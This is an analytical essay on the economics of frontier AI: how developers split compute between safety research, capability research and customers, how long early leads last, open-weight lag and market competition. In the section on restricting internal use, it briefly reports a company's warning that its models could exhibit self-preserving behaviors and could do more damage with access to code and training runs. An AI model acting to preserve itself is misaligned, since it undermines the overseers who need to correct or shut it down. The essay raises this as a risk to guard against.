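Safety research competes with customers and capability research for the same chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether compute for safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research. In the reference case, a developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At those shares, with total compute doubling every six months, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can do a programmer's job to one that outperforms the best human experts.

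The pace of capability research in the model is

φ × √(x × K),

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ is how productive the current AI makes that research. φ rises tenfold over the 18 months. Because of the square root, halving x cuts the pace by only 29%. The developer finishes 4.1 months later, instead of the 7.5 months that the delay would be without growth in compute.

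In the model, more capable AI is more dangerous, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Doubling safety research's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up this learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. A regulator divides the compute to minimise the chance of permanently losing human control, while limiting customers' losses and the delay to each advance.

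If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during those 18 months, their share can fall from 45% to about 35% and the safety share can rise from 5% to almost 15%. If the developer does more of the safety research early, when its results can protect against more of what follows, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as a scenario rather than an estimate. If the probability starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

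Whether customers are the right source of compute depends on what happens to capability research's half of the chips once that research is complete. If customers can use those chips, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot when research is delayed. Taking compute from customers now then removes about a third more danger for each unit of service lost than taking it from capability research. If customers can't use the chips, they lose little from a delay. Slowing capability research then removes about a third more danger for each unit of service lost than taking compute from customers, so some compute should come from research as well. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

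Gan also applies the model to Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. If research's share of compute is above 64%, the developer loses less by taking compute from capability research than from customers, even if customers could use every chip that research frees. This is because losing a little compute delays research less when it already has so much, while customers have little to spare.

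The margin is smaller than it looks from those two percentages. The 73% includes free access to Claude, which may account for as much as 7% of the compute. That would leave 66%, which also includes safety research and ordinary internal use, so capability research alone could be below 64%.

The model also leaves out profits. A developer that had divided its compute as in the first example would lose about the same amount whether it took the last chip from customers or from research, because the chip would earn as much in either use. It would need a reason besides profit to prefer cutting one over the other. Gan's regulator has such a reason, because it values the reduction in danger from slower research.

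### Would a developer keep its best model to itself?

A developer can use a model and sell it at the same time, since one copy of the weights can do research while another serves customers. If chips are scarce, the developer can raise the price or limit usage. A commercial reason to keep the model entirely private would therefore have to involve rivals, who could train their own models on its outputs or use it to speed up their research.

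Suppose a release would earn $2 billion a month for six months, a total of $12 billion, but would help rivals catch up three months sooner. If each month of the lead is worth $3 billion, the release costs $9 billion and the developer should go ahead. If each month is worth $5 billion, as it might be if AI greatly speeds up the research that improves it, the release costs $15 billion and the developer should keep the model private. It would still need investors to pay for its compute in the meantime, which would be expensive for Anthropic because of its contracts.

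Anthropic's latest release doesn't look like an attempt to keep its best model off the market. On November 9, 2026, the company brought out Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are built on one shared model. Mythos is available only to organisations that pass checks for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Misuse in these fields could do great harm, so the restriction fits a safety motive better than a commercial one. A company worried mainly about rivals would also have less reason to sell Fable, because they could learn from a version of the same model.

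However, a developer might impose the same restriction for safety or for profit. If it fears misuse by outsiders, it can keep its strongest model from them and continue using it for research, as it would to protect a lead. The motives would be easier to tell apart over time. If the reason is safety, access should widen as safeguards improve, whereas a developer with a commercial motive might admit harmless customers but still exclude competing AI companies after it has solved the safety problem.

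Restrictions on the developer's own use are more informative because they slow down its research. They make sense if the danger comes from the model itself. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Such a model could do more damage with access to the company's code and training runs than in a customer's chat window. UA.News reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and create its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. If Anthropic still requires that oversight when full automation would be faster, it will give up some of the research speed its business plan depends on.

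## What could make an early lead last?

Keeping a new model private, or using chips for research instead of customers, pays off only if the lead lasts long enough to earn the money back. Economists have studied this problem in older industries as first-mover advantage, the extra profit that a company earns because it arrived before its rivals. The standard account is a review of the research by Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), *First-Mover Advantages*, which lists three sources:

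- The pioneer learns sooner. Its costs fall with experience, and it may win patents or research races.
- It gets hold of scarce inputs, such as raw materials or good locations, before anyone else can.
- Its customers would have to spend money or effort to change suppliers, which economists call a switching cost.

The review also lists four advantages of entering a market late. Followers can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, and they can wait to see which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may give them a way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to change a business that has done well. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when the company already had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic still got ahead of Google, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in the law review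 essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

Later research cast doubt on the advantage of being first. In 1993, Golder and Tellis found that nearly half of pioneers had failed and that earlier studies had often counted successful followers as pioneers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. A 2003 study found that being first reduced long-run profits on average. European phone companies that were early with second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. That case looks especially relevant to AI, where a new generation of models arrives every few months. However, a lead in AI might last longer because AI could do the research for its own successor, which few of the pioneers' products in these studies could do.

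### Being first and being large

Some advantages that people credit to being first actually come from being the largest or richest. One way to identify these is to ask which advantages a rich latecomer with an equally good model could buy.

A rival could not easily win customers who have built another developer's model into their work. In the bookkeeping example, a firm spent $64,000 to set up the AI. Suppose it buys 2,000 jobs a year at $8 each and a rival offers the same work for $6. Switching would save $4,000 a year, so if the firm had to spend the $64,000 again, it would need 16 years to recover it. The first seller can therefore charge more than its rival and still keep the customer. But this advantage goes to whoever was first with that customer, and AI may weaken it. If the rival's model could handle the new set-up for $2,000, switching would pay for itself in six months.

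How much data a developer gets from users depends more on how many it has than on whether it was first. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of a paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose data then improve the model. A latecomer that already had a popular search engine could get plenty of users too. Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data still matters much. They argue that most recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in environments that engineers build and learns from its successes. They call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant" to this. That seems too strong, because customers' requests show a developer which jobs are valuable and where its agents fail. But a developer may learn most of this from its first few million users, in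 which case having more users than its rivals wouldn't keep widening its lead in ability.

A developer can also reserve chips and electricity before its rivals do, as Anthropic does with its long contracts. This holds rivals back only until suppliers can build more. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. But to sign first, a developer needs money and confidence more than the best model. Marvin Lieberman writes in his encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) that pre-empting resources seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

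Staff are harder to reserve than chips. Researchers may prefer to join the developer with the best model, but they can resign, and a rival will probably pay more for someone who knows the leader's methods. Cheaper capital is mostly an advantage of size. If investors accept a return two percentage points lower on $100 billion, the developer saves $2 billion a year, but an established company with large profits could get the same terms without having led.

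Research feedback is the advantage most closely tied to being first. A latecomer can't recover the months in which only the leader had a better automated researcher. But those months may add little or no time to the lead. Suppose the leader's new model doubles the speed of its research, and a rival gets an equally good model three months later. By then, the leader has done what used to be six months of research. The rival now works at double speed too, so it also needs three months to do that research. The lead is still three months, although the gap in ability between their models has grown.

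In this example, research feedback makes a lead more valuable but doesn't make it last longer. To extend the lead, the leader would have to use its better model to gain something the rival then lacks, such as chips or the revenue to pay for more experiments.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Suppose a lead in ability feeds itself at rate f, because the leader uses its better model to improve further, and erodes at rate d, because rivals copy its methods or hire its staff. A lead that starts at G(0) will after t months be

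G(t) = G(0) × e^((f − d)t).

The lead halves in about seven months if f is 5% a month and d is 15%, and doubles in about 14 months if f is 15% and d is 10%. Only the difference between the two rates matters, so a small error in either can reverse a forecast. With f at 12% and d at 10%, the lead doubles in just under three years, and with the rates swapped it halves in the same time. After six months the lead would be 13% larger in the first case and 11% smaller in the second, and the two would be hard to tell apart with existing benchmarks.

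An advantage of size works differently. Suppose a larger developer gains a fixed amount c each month, because it can run more experiments than its rival however far ahead it is. The lead then changes at the rate

c + (f − d) × G,

and if erosion is stronger than feedback, it settles at c ÷ (d − f). Measure the lead in months of progress, and let c be 0.3 and d exceed f by 10% a month. The lead settles at three months and stays there for as long as the developer keeps its extra resources. It doesn't matter who was ahead at the start. A latecomer with the same resources would overtake the pioneer and end up with the same three-month lead.

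By itself, a lead that lasts for years is therefore poor evidence of feedback, because the leading developer may just have more chips.

### Are frontier models a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more companies could. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, then for any way of dividing the work between two companies,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

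Railways are the classic example of how high upfront costs can protect an early lead, because a second company has to lay its own track before it can carry anyone. Frontier models look similar, since training one costs a great deal and copying it afterwards costs almost nothing.

Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to train frontier models, and customers buy $60 billion of AI work, which costs $9 billion in inference to supply. One developer could supply it all for $19 billion, while two would need $29 billion because both have to train. But the number of developers that can survive depends on how much revenue is left to pay for training after inference. At these prices $51 billion is left, so five equal developers could just cover their costs. If competition halved the price and customers bought the same amount of work, $21 billion would be left, enough for two. A market ten times as large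 at the original price would have room for 51, unless developers responded by spending more on training, as they have done so far.

When Korinek and Vipra surveyed the market in October 2024, it was far from a monopoly. Fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their variable costs. But Korinek and Vipra feared one or a few companies would come to dominate the market as training costs grew. They expected a single training run to cost billions of dollars within a few years, and thought user inertia and research feedback might then keep the leaders ahead.

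Goldstein and Salib object that this analysis came before the spread of reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, and before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released cheap, capable models. (The INET article does mention o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but not what it would mean for user data.) For their main argument, about what they call fast following, they cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost $125 million in two years. GPT-4 cost over $100 million in 2023, and DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million in late 2024. Neither figure includes the cost of the research behind the model.

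They add that ability rises slowly with training compute. If a model's error were proportional to compute^(−0.05), for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error rate only 12% higher. Customers may also want more than one supplier, since one model may be better at code and another at mathematics.

Anthropic's prospectus appears to weaken another of their arguments, that training costs are small next to demand. They compare a training run of about $1 billion with the $13 billion that OpenAI was expected to earn in 2025, but a developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost more than twice as much as its inference for customers.

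Fast following still seems a good reason to expect competition, at least for abilities that already exist. How much it reduces the prize for human-level AI depends on whether customers will want even better models afterwards. If most of the work in the wage pool needs only a certain level of ability, the first developer to reach that level can charge high prices until a follower offers the same ability for less. If customers keep paying extra for better models, building the best ones stays profitable, and the cost of doing so keeps most followers out.

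Goldstein and Salib describe a world of the first kind in 2045. Four developers have automated about 6% of a world economy much larger than today's, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profit margins at 1%, so each makes $100 billion a year, which the most successful technology companies can match today.

### RAND's model of lasting dominance

Sytsma asks when an early lead between two rival economies turns into what he calls a decisive economic advantage. In that situation the gap between them feeds itself, and the follower can't close it by its own efforts in any useful time. His model follows four gaps:

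- x, the technology gap, in how good each side's AI is;
- z, the deployment gap, in how much of its work each side gives to AI;
- h, the hardware gap, in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI;
- κ (kappa), the capital gap, in ordinary buildings and equipment per person.

He measures all of them in logarithms, so a gap that doubles turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one. The income gap y follows from the others. Capital receives 30% of income in the model, so when there is enough hardware,

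y = 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z).

Once the leader's initial head start is over, the technology, deployment and hardware gaps change each year by

- technology: λₓx + βz
- deployment: ρx + λ_z z
- hardware: μy + λₕh.

Each λ (lambda) is the rate at which a gap changes by itself. It is usually negative, because the follower copies and catches up. β is how much wider use improves the leader's AI, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much of a higher income goes into hardware. If the deployment gap becomes larger than the hardware gap, the hardware shortage narrows it, and AI improves only through the work that the hardware can run, so h replaces z in the technology equation.

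This gives four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and how fast investment in ordinary capital responds:

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | Better AI and wider use feed each other | Income buys hardware, which allows wider use, which improves AI |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same loop, but the income gap opens later | The hardware loop, with delays while capital builds up |

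With enough hardware, an early lead dies away if two conditions hold:

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓ × λ_z > β × ρ.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year if left alone, so the product of the two λs is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the lead shrinks towards zero at about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead eventually grows at about 10% a year. Each gap would still shrink if left alone in the second example, but each widens the other faster than the follower catches up. If λₓ is positive, the technology gap grows on its own, as it would if better AI did ever faster AI research. The second condition then fails however quickly the deployment gap closes.

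Slow capital doesn't change this test. It only delays the effect on income.

When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts fast, the corresponding conditions are

λₓ + λₕ + μ < 0 and λₓ × (λₕ + μ) > β × μ.

A chip shortage holds the leader back at first, but a richer leader can also buy hardware faster than the follower. If the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20% a year and μ is 0.05, the lead grows only if β is above 0.6. If μ is 0.1, β only has to be above 0.2. With both scarce hardware and slow capital, whether the lead grows depends on the technology, hardware and capital gaps together.

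### How often did the leader pull away?

Nobody knows the values of these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gained extra technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. This gain then faded, and the simulation continued to year 20. He counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The table gives results for the shortest and longest head starts.

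| Head start | Capital | Lead dies away | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold by year 20 | 100-fold by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly affected how often the lead disappeared. In the growth-and-erosion formula, too, a larger G(0) makes the lead larger at every later date, but whether the lead grows depends on f and d. In the middle group of runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

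In total, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap. The technology gap was self-reinforcing (λₓ was positive) in 1,942 of them, and these took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in another 80 runs, and the loop between better AI and wider use drove it in only two. Those 82 runs generally took longer.

The share of runs that ended in dominance, 51%, depends mostly on how likely self-reinforcing research is, which the simulations don't try to estimate, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of dominance. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs. Some 78% of those roughly 2,500 runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. The rough estimate based on engineers' reports suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to make research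 self-reinforcing.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's gain stays out of the follower's reach. The gap would then widen by about 0.5 a year, but in the model it grows at a rate of 50% of its own size. Starting from a gap of 0.5, a leader needs about eight years to have technology 100 times as good as the follower's if the gap widens by a fixed 0.5 a year, and about four and a half if it grows at a rate of 50% a year. The simulations may therefore show dominance arriving too soon when research feedback is strong.

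### How waiting reduces the value of intervening

Sytsma also tests how the follower could respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, for instance through controls on advanced chips. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The follower acts when the leader's income first reaches five times its own. The table shows how often this prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

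| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower began early enough, but its success rate fell quickly as the follower waited. When it failed, it delayed the outcome by only 1.3 years on average. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early start dates, while weaker denial lost more of its effect as the follower waited. Sytsma concludes that when the follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. His results support this best in the runs with self-reinforcing technology.

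The poor results in those runs are partly due to the small size of the policies he chose. Even strong denial lowers λₓ by only 0.06. Positive values of λₓ run up to 0.50, so this reduction stops the technology gap from reinforcing itself in only about one draw in eight. A government that could interfere much more with the leader's research might do better.

### From economies to companies

The model describes economies, so its percentages don't apply directly to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can keep AI under control. When Sytsma relaxes the first assumption in an appendix, wider use of AI adds less to income while people still do much of the work, but dominance remains possible. The model also keeps the rates of catching up constant, however far behind the follower is. Sytsma notes that if a follower caught up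 faster from further behind, a gap that grows forever in the model might instead settle at a large but finite size.

Both loops apply to companies, since a developer can improve its models through use and can spend its income on more compute. We have to compare each whole loop with the speed at which rivals catch up, because two moderate links can together sustain a lead that neither could sustain alone. The point about head starts should also apply. A developer that reaches human-level AI a year ahead of its rivals would earn more than one a month ahead, but the extra months would not by themselves make the lead permanent.

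A company's lead is easier to erode than a country's. In the model, the follower's investment in hardware depends on its income, but a developer that is behind can also sell shares to investors who expect it to catch up, rent chips from the leader's own cloud supplier and train its AI on the leader's outputs. The leading developer may also have less to reinvest than a leading country would. When AI makes a country's companies more productive, the savings stay largely in that country even if competition passes them on to customers, whereas a developer loses any savings it passes on.

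A country that falls behind economically still has its workers, land and tax revenue, and can try again later. But a developer with large compute contracts and too few customers may run out of money within a year or two. If its investors give up while the leader is still ahead, a lead that would have disappeared in another year could become permanent.

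## How quickly have leads worn away so far?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead changed 17 times between then and the end of June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI produced these figures, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

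### What counts as a change of lead

The index combines a model's benchmark results into one score, and Epoch AI scores only models with at least four results. The leader on a given day is the model with the highest score. A new leader can therefore come from the same company as the previous one, and can be ahead by only a fraction of a point.

For first-mover advantage, a company's lead matters more than a single model's. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024, o1 replaced it in December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on March 31, 2025. OpenAI therefore led for six and a half months, although neither of its models led for much more than three. Google then led for 16 days before OpenAI retook the lead with o3. Using Epoch's data, the data-visualisation group Globaia counts only 12 changes in the leading company since GPT-4. Its count probably runs into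 the autumn of 2026, since its top score is far above that of any model released by May. If so, companies have held the lead for an average of a little under three months at a time.

Some of the changes in the lead may be noise. Six models that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released between February and April 2026 scored within about 1.5 points of one another, and the margin of error for each spans more than ten points. The errors are partly shared, so comparisons between two models are more precise than these margins suggest. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 1.5 points is less than six weeks of progress. The ranking on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, has also changed dozens of times in three years, and the difference between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July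 2026* (2026). The record is therefore stronger evidence that several companies have stayed close together than that there were 17 real overtakings.

### How far behind are the free models?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Once such a model matches a leader's ability, customers can get that ability for little more than the cost of compute. The open-weight lag, the time these models take to catch up, is therefore a rough guide to how long a developer can charge a high price for a new ability.

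Epoch AI measures this lag for each day by taking the best open model then available and finding the last date when no model in the world was better. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on these scores Kimi was at least five months behind. The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

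Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch also re-estimates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these re-estimates. This test is generous to open models and gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so six months seems the better estimate.

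Two autumn 2026 updates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* concern particular abilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index, from the research firm Artificial Analysis, to measure how far behind a single open model was when it was released.

| Comparison | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's index | 3 months |
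| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Open and closed models, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

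The longer lags in the autumn come from narrower tests, so they don't show that open models are falling behind. But the general index may overstate how good open models are. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that their developers haven't released.

A single release can also mislead. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as evidence of how fast an American lead can shrink. Yet Epoch's October figure for cybersecurity is still within Amodei's range.

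### How do rivals catch up?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with a tenth of the compute can stay within months of the leaders. A method that helps every company equally leaves the gap unchanged, so he looks for methods that help followers more.

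Followers can copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Knowing that an approach works probably helps followers a good deal, because they can put all their effort into it. But a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

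Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. But the leading developers also hire from their smaller rivals, and they pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho doubts that copying ideas and hiring rivals' staff could together make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Ho thinks training on a leader's outputs helps followers most. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion weights per token. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion weights scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72% for R1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Copying a model this way is cheap, since about 4 billion tokens of output are enough. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. Ho guesses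 that copying reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. The follower would still have to let its model learn by trial and error, and the leader can cut off the supply of outputs by keeping its best model private.

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms close the rest of the gap, but slowly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to match today's best model. If using the leader's outputs cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four, the follower needs only a further 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, which takes about 11 months. The observed lags of four to seven months are shorter still, so followers must also be gaining from copied methods or putting more of their compute into one large training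 run.

Most of these routes would work less well for a follower with far fewer chips than the leader. Ho concludes that compute matters most in deciding who can compete at the frontier. He expects American data-centre construction and chip export controls to keep the gap with China from narrowing much in the next two or three years.

### Is the market for models competitive?

The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, also tracks which models offer the best quality at each price. Three years ago, two developers had a model in that group. Eight do now, and a model typically stays in the group for only a few months.

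A developer can join this group with a mediocre model if the price is low enough, so the eight companies in it could not necessarily each replace the leader. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning a few large companies dominate it, and expects the risks to competition to grow. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Some of these suppliers could favour their own models, or a developer could give its most capable model only to selected partners.

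### Do customers follow the best model?

Many customers don't need the best model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the price. The chief executive of the software company Kong said that use of open-weight models had surged in the past quarter because the leading models were too expensive.

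Usage on OpenRouter seems to confirm this. Graylin reports that six of the ten most used models there on May 31, 2026 were Chinese open models. But programmers go to OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, and most people who use Claude don't do so through OpenRouter. Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $30, so V4 Pro could sell ten times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and bring in less than a third as much revenue from them.

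Some customers switch quickly to a better model. On the 2025 leaderboard of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, the top model changed nearly every month, according to Graylin. But *State of AI*, the study of OpenRouter traffic, found that the earliest users of some models kept using them far longer than later users did. A model that is first to do a job well may keep those users after it loses the lead. Large businesses also seem to be staying with Anthropic. As a group, its customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much with it, though they may be spending more with its rivals too.

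Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a partial test, because the company kept selling while its models lost ground to its rivals'. Revenue growth slowed sharply, to 45% over three months by the early figures Mowshowitz used and 47% by the final ones. He attributes this mainly to model quality, saying that people disliked three successive versions of Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention with Fable, and claims that people use AI less in the summer. But Astra can't explain much of the slowdown, because OpenAI only began releasing it in September, the last month of the quarter.

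The case shows that a developer can grow by almost half in three months despite a weak period, so customers didn't leave in large numbers. It can't show how much business Anthropic lost because its models were weaker, since other possible causes, including a chip shortage, were present in the same quarter. Individual customers' records would be much better evidence. If firms that already pay for both Claude and a rival shift their spending within weeks of a new release, a lead is worth a lot while it lasts and very little afterwards.

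### What did earlier innovators keep?

Golder and Tellis (1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. The companies that became early leaders had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. These findings are a good reason to doubt that being first is enough. They are weaker evidence about AI, where the likely pioneers are rich companies with large existing businesses and followers arrive within months. A pioneer that fails after 13 years may also have earned a great deal before then.

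In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If human-level AI produced a gain of $10 trillion a year, innovators would keep $220 billion a year at that rate.

That small share of the gain is still a very large income. A developer that received a third of it would make about $73 billion a year, close to the $75 billion that Anthropic would need to earn to justify its offer price at 20 times earnings. Customers could therefore get nearly all the benefit of AI without today's investors having overpaid, as long as the total gain is large enough and few companies split the innovators' share.

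The 2.2% may not apply to AI, however. It is an average over a whole economy, including many small improvements that competitors could easily copy. Some innovators, such as the owner of a drug patent, keep far more. An AI developer can keep its weights secret and charge for every use, and while chips are scarce, rivals with equally good models may not be able to serve all of its customers. But the best open models are only months behind, whereas a patent lasts 20 years, so the developers' share could also be lower than 2.2%. Chip designers and the companies that build products with AI would take part of the innovators' share, and the first developer would have to divide the rest with the second and third.

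### Is the windfall a mirage?

Graylin argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that the first developer to reach AGI will win no lasting monopoly. His case rests on five premises:

1. There is no finish line, because AGI has many definitions and progress is continuous.
2. Rivals close the gap even when governments restrict their access to chips.
3. The leader changes often, and customers have no loyalty.
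4. Most work needs only a good-enough model, which costs far less than the best one.
5. Competition passes the savings from AI on to the firms that use it, and then to consumers.

The absence of a finish line counts against the idea that one company wins everything on a particular day, but a company can still profit from having a better product. Graylin's comparison is America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years, yet four years without a rival would be worth an enormous amount to an AI developer.

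There is good evidence that rivals have stayed close behind the leaders, but it isn't clear that they have got closer. Graylin overstates the evidence when he writes that the gap with China has only narrowed. He cites the Stanford AI Index, which puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, but that is a difference in score, and scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark. Measured in time, open models fell slightly further behind between 2025 and 2026, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI notes that Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening.

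Frequent changes of leader are well documented, but "no loyalty" is too strong, because Anthropic's existing customers now spend much more. The premise that customers will settle for good-enough models is right for routine work. Yet Anthropic's sales grew many times over while much cheaper models were on the market, perhaps because fewer mistakes mean less human checking. The size of the prize depends heavily on how much of the $40 trillion of knowledge work is routine in this sense, which nobody has measured.

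The fifth premise holds once several developers can do the same work, but it has little bearing on the months before that. Graylin supports it with the example of Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom. Cisco's shares fell by at least 86% after March 2000 and didn't return to their peak until December 2025. Its investors paid too much for a company that was right about the technology, and Anthropic's may be doing the same. But Cisco's revenue kept growing, so its history is a warning about share prices more than about the income of market leaders.

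Together, the premises make a convincing case against a lasting monopoly for today's kinds of model. A developer could still earn a large income from a series of short leads, especially if it uses the earnings from each lead to pay for the next.

### Would a short lead be worth more if AI did the research?

All of this evidence comes from years when people did most of the research. They read one another's papers, changed employers and needed months to turn an idea into a model. Ho doubts that followers can fully make up for a shortage of compute, and points out that the leading companies can run more of the best AIs to speed up their own research. In April he thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

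At the present pace, seven weeks of progress adds about 2 points on Epoch's index. If AI made research ten times as fast, seven weeks would add about 19 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and o1. Imitation might also become harder. An employee who leaves takes less knowledge with them if thousands of AI agents made the discoveries, and rivals can't train on the outputs of a model that its developer uses only internally.

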